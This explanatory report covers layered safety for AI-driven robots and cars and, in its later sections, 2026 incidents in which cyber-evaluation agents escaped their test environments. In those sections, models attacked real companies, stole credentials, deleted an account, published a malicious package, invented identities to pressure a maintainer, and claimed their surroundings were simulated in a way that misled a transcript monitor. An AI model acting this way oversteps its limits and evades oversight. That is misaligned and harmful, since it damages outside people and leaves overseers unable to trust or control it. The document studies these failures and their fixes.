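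The team then put VLPSA on a real arm that moved a banana into a bowl. The model chose new actions 10 times a second, the software updated its safety function 40 times a second, and the filter corrected commands 150 times a second. The filter could therefore respond to a hand entering the workspace before the model produced its next plan. In the demonstrations, the arm avoided clutter that it hit without the filter, and it completed two transfers while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The paper gives no collision rates for the real arm, so the evidence for the method is much weaker outside simulation.

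On the real arm, the filter also depended on knowing which objects the robot was supposed to touch. The robot couldn't pick up a banana while keeping its distance from it, so the software identified the banana and the bowl from the task description and removed them from the map of obstacles. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model could identify such objects in future. A motion limit can therefore come to rely on the kind of judgement it was meant to make unnecessary. A wrong choice would remove an object the robot should avoid, and even a correctly working filter would not stop the arm from hitting it.

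### Dangers that speed and distance don't describe

A robot can hand someone a hot pan without exceeding any speed or force limit. The filter has to allow contact for the handover, which is when the heat becomes dangerous. A robot can also produce a toxic gas by pouring one chemical into another at a safe speed. Both cases are consistent with the proof, which covers only what h measures.

An engineer who foresees a hazard can sometimes add it to h. With a thermometer on the flask, for example, h could be the difference between the mixture's temperature and a limit. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which proposes another filter for vision-language-action models, cites work by Brunke and colleagues that used barrier functions for constraints based on meaning instead of geometry. But a person or model has to identify the hazard first. As with RoboGuard's formulas, the proof doesn't cover that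 step.

Such hazards therefore still require the planner's own caution, which can be very weak. In September 2026, the group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robot model MolmoAct2 controlled real two-armed robots. Popular AI (2026) reported in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* that the models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials of five deliberately hazardous tasks. Twenty of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were split evenly among the models and tasks, that model refused this task every time, and the other 280 trials produced only two refusals.

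Refusals alone don't show how often the robot's arms would have hurt someone, since a robot that doesn't refuse can still fail at the task through clumsiness. A motion limit might prevent a stabbing if the map includes the person and the filter treats the knife as part of the arm, but it would not stop the robot from putting poison in a cup.

### Gemini Robotics and the ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind combines both kinds of protection in Gemini Robotics, its family of models for robots. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* presents the approach as slices of Swiss cheese labelled semantic, physical and operational safety. Semantic safety means recognizing when the objects involved or the people nearby make an action dangerous. Physical safety includes collision avoidance, which *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) assigns to low-level subsystems that the robot triggers "when needed".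 For operational safety, the company refers to existing industrial standards.

Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, also divides the work of controlling the robot. A reasoning model called ER 2 talks to people, plans the task and tracks its progress, while a vision-language-action model moves the body. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced a newer version of the movement model on 10 November.

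Google DeepMind tests semantic safety with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues presented ASIMOV-2.0, which tests whether models can judge how likely and how serious an injury would be, respect the limits of a particular robot, and notice danger developing in a video. Its examples include hazards that a speed limit doesn't cover, such as a box that is too heavy to lift and a hot cup of coffee that a robot shouldn't hand to a child.

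According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, every leading model in that test broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, the physics and the images together. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer ones have since replaced. Jindal and colleagues also found that models recognised dangers less well in images and video than in text, and that small models and those with less time to reason usually did worse. Urgent decisions are therefore hard to leave to the model. If it takes a second to respond, a person walking at 1.5 m/s has moved 1.5 m, whereas a fast filter can respond within a few hundredths of a second.

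Later tests more closely match what the model does in a robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which followed in November, tests resistance to unsafe requests that look like routine tasks.

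The tests measure different parts of the system:

| Test | What it scores | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV-2.0 | Judgements about injuries, a robot's limits and danger in videos | Semantic safety, without a moving robot |
| ASIMOV-Agentic | Refusing unsafe tool calls, predicting feasibility, asking for help | Semantic safety, in the model's role as coordinator |
| Human proximity tests | Noticing people nearby | The model's decision to trigger a physical safeguard |
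| ASIMOV-Jailbreak | Resisting disguised unsafe requests | Semantic safety under attack |
| SafeLIBERO | Collisions and completed tasks in simulation | The movement model together with a motion filter |

ASIMOV scores don't show whether the brakes work or whether a site's rules keep people out of the robot's reach. *ARC* similarly calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient because the benchmark doesn't certify a whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. This argument helps make the case for *ARC*'s own certification scheme, which is meant to fill the gap, but it is sound.

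Parada reports that in proximity tests, ER 2 has become better at noticing people, calling safety tools and stopping the robot when someone comes too close. In a Simplex design, a trusted monitor decides when to stop. If ER 2 makes that decision instead and overlooks a person, it will also fail to call the stop, so both layers miss the same case. Google DeepMind described stopping for people in Gemini Robotics 1.5 as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and its model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to rely on the model for work in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Read literally, that rules out many jobs near people unless the robot has other safeguards.

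A headline score can also be for a different part of the system from the one a buyer has in mind. In November, Google DeepMind reported 99.5% jailbreak resistance for Gemini 4 Argon and 82% for ER 2. Argon is a general model that the company said had served as a simulation engine in developing Gemini Robotics 2.5. As EconoTimes noted in *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), the company also didn't identify the 99.5% as an ASIMOV-Jailbreak score. The figure therefore doesn't measure a robot running version 2.5. A factory trial with Mercedes-Benz did use the whole robot, but its 96% success rate measures how often the robot picked and packed parts correctly, not how safely.

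### Offline scores and actual driving

Self-driving car researchers have long compared tests of a part with tests of the whole. In an offline (open-loop) test, the driving model receives recordings of human drivers and predicts what to do next, but its predictions don't move the car. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and has to deal with the results of its own decisions.

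Codevilla and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with the same offline prediction error could drive very differently. For example, one model might steer 2 cm too far right at every step, while another alternates between 2 cm too far right and 2 cm too far left. Offline, both have an error of 2 cm, because each prediction starts from the human driver's position. After 50 steps of driving without correction, the first car is a metre off course, while the second is still in its lane. They also found that better test data and a better measure of error could make offline results agree more closely with driving performance.

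Newer offline scores do more than compare paths. The NAVSIM benchmark also scores progress and whether the planned path would cause a collision. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, for the eight driving methods with complete data on both. The overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.90, far higher than for the chat and tool-use rankings.

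Even so, a buyer could choose the wrong method. If eight methods were ranked offline and each neighbouring pair (first and second, third and fourth, and so on) swapped places on the road, the correlation would still be about 0.90, but the best method offline would come second. The study found such reversals. *DriveE2E* (2025) also found one among five older models. UniAD and VAD didn't keep a consistent order, although the worst model offline also drove worst.

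The offline collision score alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop driving. With eight methods, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about a quarter of the time. *iPad* (2025) found a negative correlation across 20 saved versions of its own driving model. One reason may be that the other cars in a recording don't react. A human driver might slow down for a car that is changing lanes, but a recorded car follows its original path and drives into it.

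The closed-loop score in these results penalises slow driving and running out of time as well as collisions, so a cautious method that avoids every collision can still score poorly. The published correlations therefore mix safety with usefulness, as a robot's task completion rate does when collisions end the task. They don't prove that the collision score fails to predict collisions. To test that, researchers would have to compare offline collisions with closed-loop collisions.

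*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives further reasons why offline and closed-loop tests disagree. Offline tests can penalise a good manoeuvre because the human driver chose another, while closed-loop results depend on the car's controller and the simulator, neither of which appears in the recordings. Some partial scores also become so high for every method that they no longer distinguish between methods, as happened with refusals in chat. The survey recommends using both kinds of test. Offline tests are practical to run on large amounts of real driving, and they can help decide which models to test in closed loop, which takes more resources.

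### The Tempe crash

A simulator can show how a driving model responds to its own mistakes, but only if the simulated car has the same safeguards as the real one. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system in control and a human operator behind the wheel.

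Volvo had equipped the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. ISHN, citing the board's findings, reported that both were off while Uber's system drove. Uber had also disabled its own system's emergency braking while the car was under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to the preliminary report quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2018). The company relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, but the system wasn't designed to alert her. Video showed her looking down just before the impact. She began to steer less than a second before the car hit Herzberg and braked only after the impact.

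Uber said that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that Uber couldn't make its own system work with Volvo's brakes at the time, Streetsblog (2019) reported. This was a real problem, because two systems that brake independently may interfere with each other, and a sudden stop in traffic can itself cause a crash. But switching off the automatic brakes left an inattentive person as the last protection against a failure of the experimental software. Uber later acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the operators' job would be.

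Adding the new driving system led Uber to remove an older protection, which made the new system's mistakes more dangerous. This is an example of compounding between layers. Even an accurate test of the standard Volvo's emergency braking would have been useless for predicting what Uber's car would do, because Uber had turned that braking off. The arrangement also reversed the order of authority in a Simplex design, where the simpler and better-tested controller can override the experimental one. Volvo's braking was a driver aid without a proof of safety, so letting it override Uber's system wouldn't have guaranteed that the car stopped in time. But it would have forced Uber to resolve the conflict between the two systems before testing the car on public roads.

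## Model tests that reached real systems in 2026

When developers measure how well a model can break into computers, they turn off the classifiers that protect the public, because those classifiers would block the test. The test setup is still an agent system, with a model, tools and a network, and the remaining safeguards have to contain the model on their own. In several tests in 2026 they failed, and models reached computers and people that had no part in the test.

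### Four cases at Anthropic

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and, on 30 July, reported three cases in which a test had reached real systems, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. In all four, a model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the environments for all four.

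Anthropic had deliberately removed the classifiers and monitoring that it adds to its products, but the models kept their safety training. Each prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

| Model | What it did | Known harm | How it ended |
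|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Lost its target through its own mistake and broke into an outsider's machine | Changed settings, took credentials and read one person's data | The run used up its budget |
| Opus 4.7, four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and user data, and deleted a user account | In the worst run, the company's system stopped responding |
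| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library of Python software | 15 outside systems ran it, and the model entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Searched the internet after its target shut down | Broke into one company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and notified the organisations in the first three cases on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

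### Open access by design

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and testers could see what a capable attacker might achieve. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the agents were not told to limit their use of the connection or to leave real people alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs live to see whether they did.

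Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people's vigilance. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

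Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. This rate is a poor estimate of how often a single agent would do so, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind.

### What a written boundary can do

In the chain rule, switching off the classifiers raises the chance that nothing stops an attempt. A network rule that blocks outside connections could still keep the effect rate outside the rig at zero. Raftari says "No internet access" is not a control, because a sentence in the prompt can only change what the model attempts.

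In a fuller assessment on 9 September, Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from points near harmful actions and inserted an instruction to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the instruction came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. It never stopped without the instruction. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so an instruction given only at the start might have had little influence by the end. A written scope is worth having because it makes the model less likely to attempt harmful actions, but it isn't a layer of protection unless a permission or network rule enforces it.

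Anthropic's prompts also falsely told the model it was offline, which probably made matters worse. The open connection made harm possible, and the false statement gave the model a reason to treat every real system it found as part of the exercise and so to be less cautious. Anthropic now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "do not access the internet," rather than as descriptions of the environment.

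### Safeguards tried on the recorded runs

Anthropic also checked whether its other safeguards would have caught the three cases from July. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, but the exercise's instructions would have triggered them immediately. Using these classifiers to protect a test of hacking ability would therefore prevent the test.

Auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. One possible reason is that auto mode is instructed not to block intended capture-the-flag work, which the research model's run closely resembled.

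A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. The model and the monitor therefore failed on the same actions, because both relied on the same bad argument. Claude Code partly protects its judge from this by withholding the agent's prose.

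### OpenAI and Google

Raftari compares Anthropic's cases with incidents at OpenAI and Google to find what they share. OpenAI's agents broke through a working boundary. They used a shared internal service to exchange messages between runs, exploited it to reach the internet, and in July entered part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. OpenAI's monitoring had detected suspicious activity on 27 June, but the evaluation continued.

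In May, during tests that Irregular ran, Google's Gemini accessed the systems of three real organisations through an internet connection that wasn't supposed to exist. Google told reporters that the model stopped in all three cases, though only after gaining access. Raftari treats this account as provisional because Google has published no technical report.

Raftari's account of Anthropic's cases agrees with the company's statements about the open connection, the number of runs and the response. Raftari sees the research model's decision to stop as a sign that testers can measure such behaviour directly instead of assuming it. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If the chance were the same and independent for every ten actions, the model would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. Luck may also have played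 a part in Google's three reported stops, and nobody has published replays of them.

The technical routes differ, but each company's testers relied on a boundary that they hadn't adequately checked against what the agent could reach. Several of the agents also faced tasks that they couldn't complete as intended. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up when its target became unreachable, but the command for ending the task didn't work, and it tried seven more times. When Anthropic gave the research model a working exit in replays, the model abandoned the task every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Raftari recommends such an exit for all agents under test. The exit is part of the environment, but it works by lowering the attempt rate.

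### Whether the model or the environment failed

In July, Anthropic called its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to act as intended). The models had received false information about their surroundings, and Anthropic was right that a closed network would have prevented the harm. But its conclusion also relied on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

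Anthropic withdrew it in September. The researchers had shown the tool outputs from Mythos 5's run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Stronger evidence made it more likely to write that the target might be real, but didn't significantly change what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet reliably kept it from publishing the package there. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, because it assumed the exercise included that company.

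AISI's case is further evidence against the operational reading, because AISI gave the agent internet access intentionally. Some of AISI's prompts gave the agent the false impression that no permitted solution existed, but it also misbehaved in runs where it had the necessary instructions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated versions of the test, the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

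AISI (2026) holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, and also that alignment failures contributed. Either a closed network or a model that stopped would have been enough to keep the test from reaching real systems, so a failure in one doesn't excuse the other. Fixing the environment is the more dependable remedy for the next test, because testers can verify a network rule but can't yet verify that a model will stop. However, a closed network might have hidden the model's attempts, and a company that plans to use the model elsewhere needs to know about them.

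### No warning before release

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misconduct this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed real and simulated clues and had no permitted solution. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse in the alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version more useful, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

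Its new tests simulate parts of the incidents. In a capture-the-flag scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In coding tasks that the model couldn't finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in 0%.

Anthropic published both rates for eight models. The rank correlation between the two rates, calculated in the same way as for the chat and tool tests, is exactly 0. Sonnet 4.6 was the fourth safest in the hacking scenario and the least safe in the coding tasks, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst in every replication. Eight models are too few to show that the two tendencies are unrelated. But even tests designed with knowledge of the incidents don't give a buyer one reliable ranking, and Anthropic cautions against inferring a precise ranking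 from them.

Another weakness of the simulations is that models can recognise them. Whenever a model did serious harm in the hacking scenario, it had correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake. The newer models' lower rates of harm may reflect better training or a better ability to recognise a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count harmful behaviour as evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems sensible, since Mythos 5's reasoning also described a real situation as a simulation.

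### New rules and a revised risk estimate

On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It then added a classifier that flags unexpected internet access or attempts to escape, rather than hacking in general. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic later reported that these blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents, but gave no miss rate.

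Anthropic also asked outside testers who work with reduced safeguards to block network access by default and verify the block before each evaluation. It asked them to confirm that the task is solvable, state the task's scope, monitor the run live, and have the model try to escape under supervision. AISI has introduced similar checks, and open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

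Before announcing these changes, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Its *Risk Report* (2026) of 14 August changed the estimate from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe, but they are relevant to the estimate because they showed what the models would attempt when other layers were missing.

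The new rating came before the September assessment, so it doesn't reflect the replays or Anthropic's change of mind about the cause. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the rating for the outside evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts and employees for a separate investigation of the four incidents.
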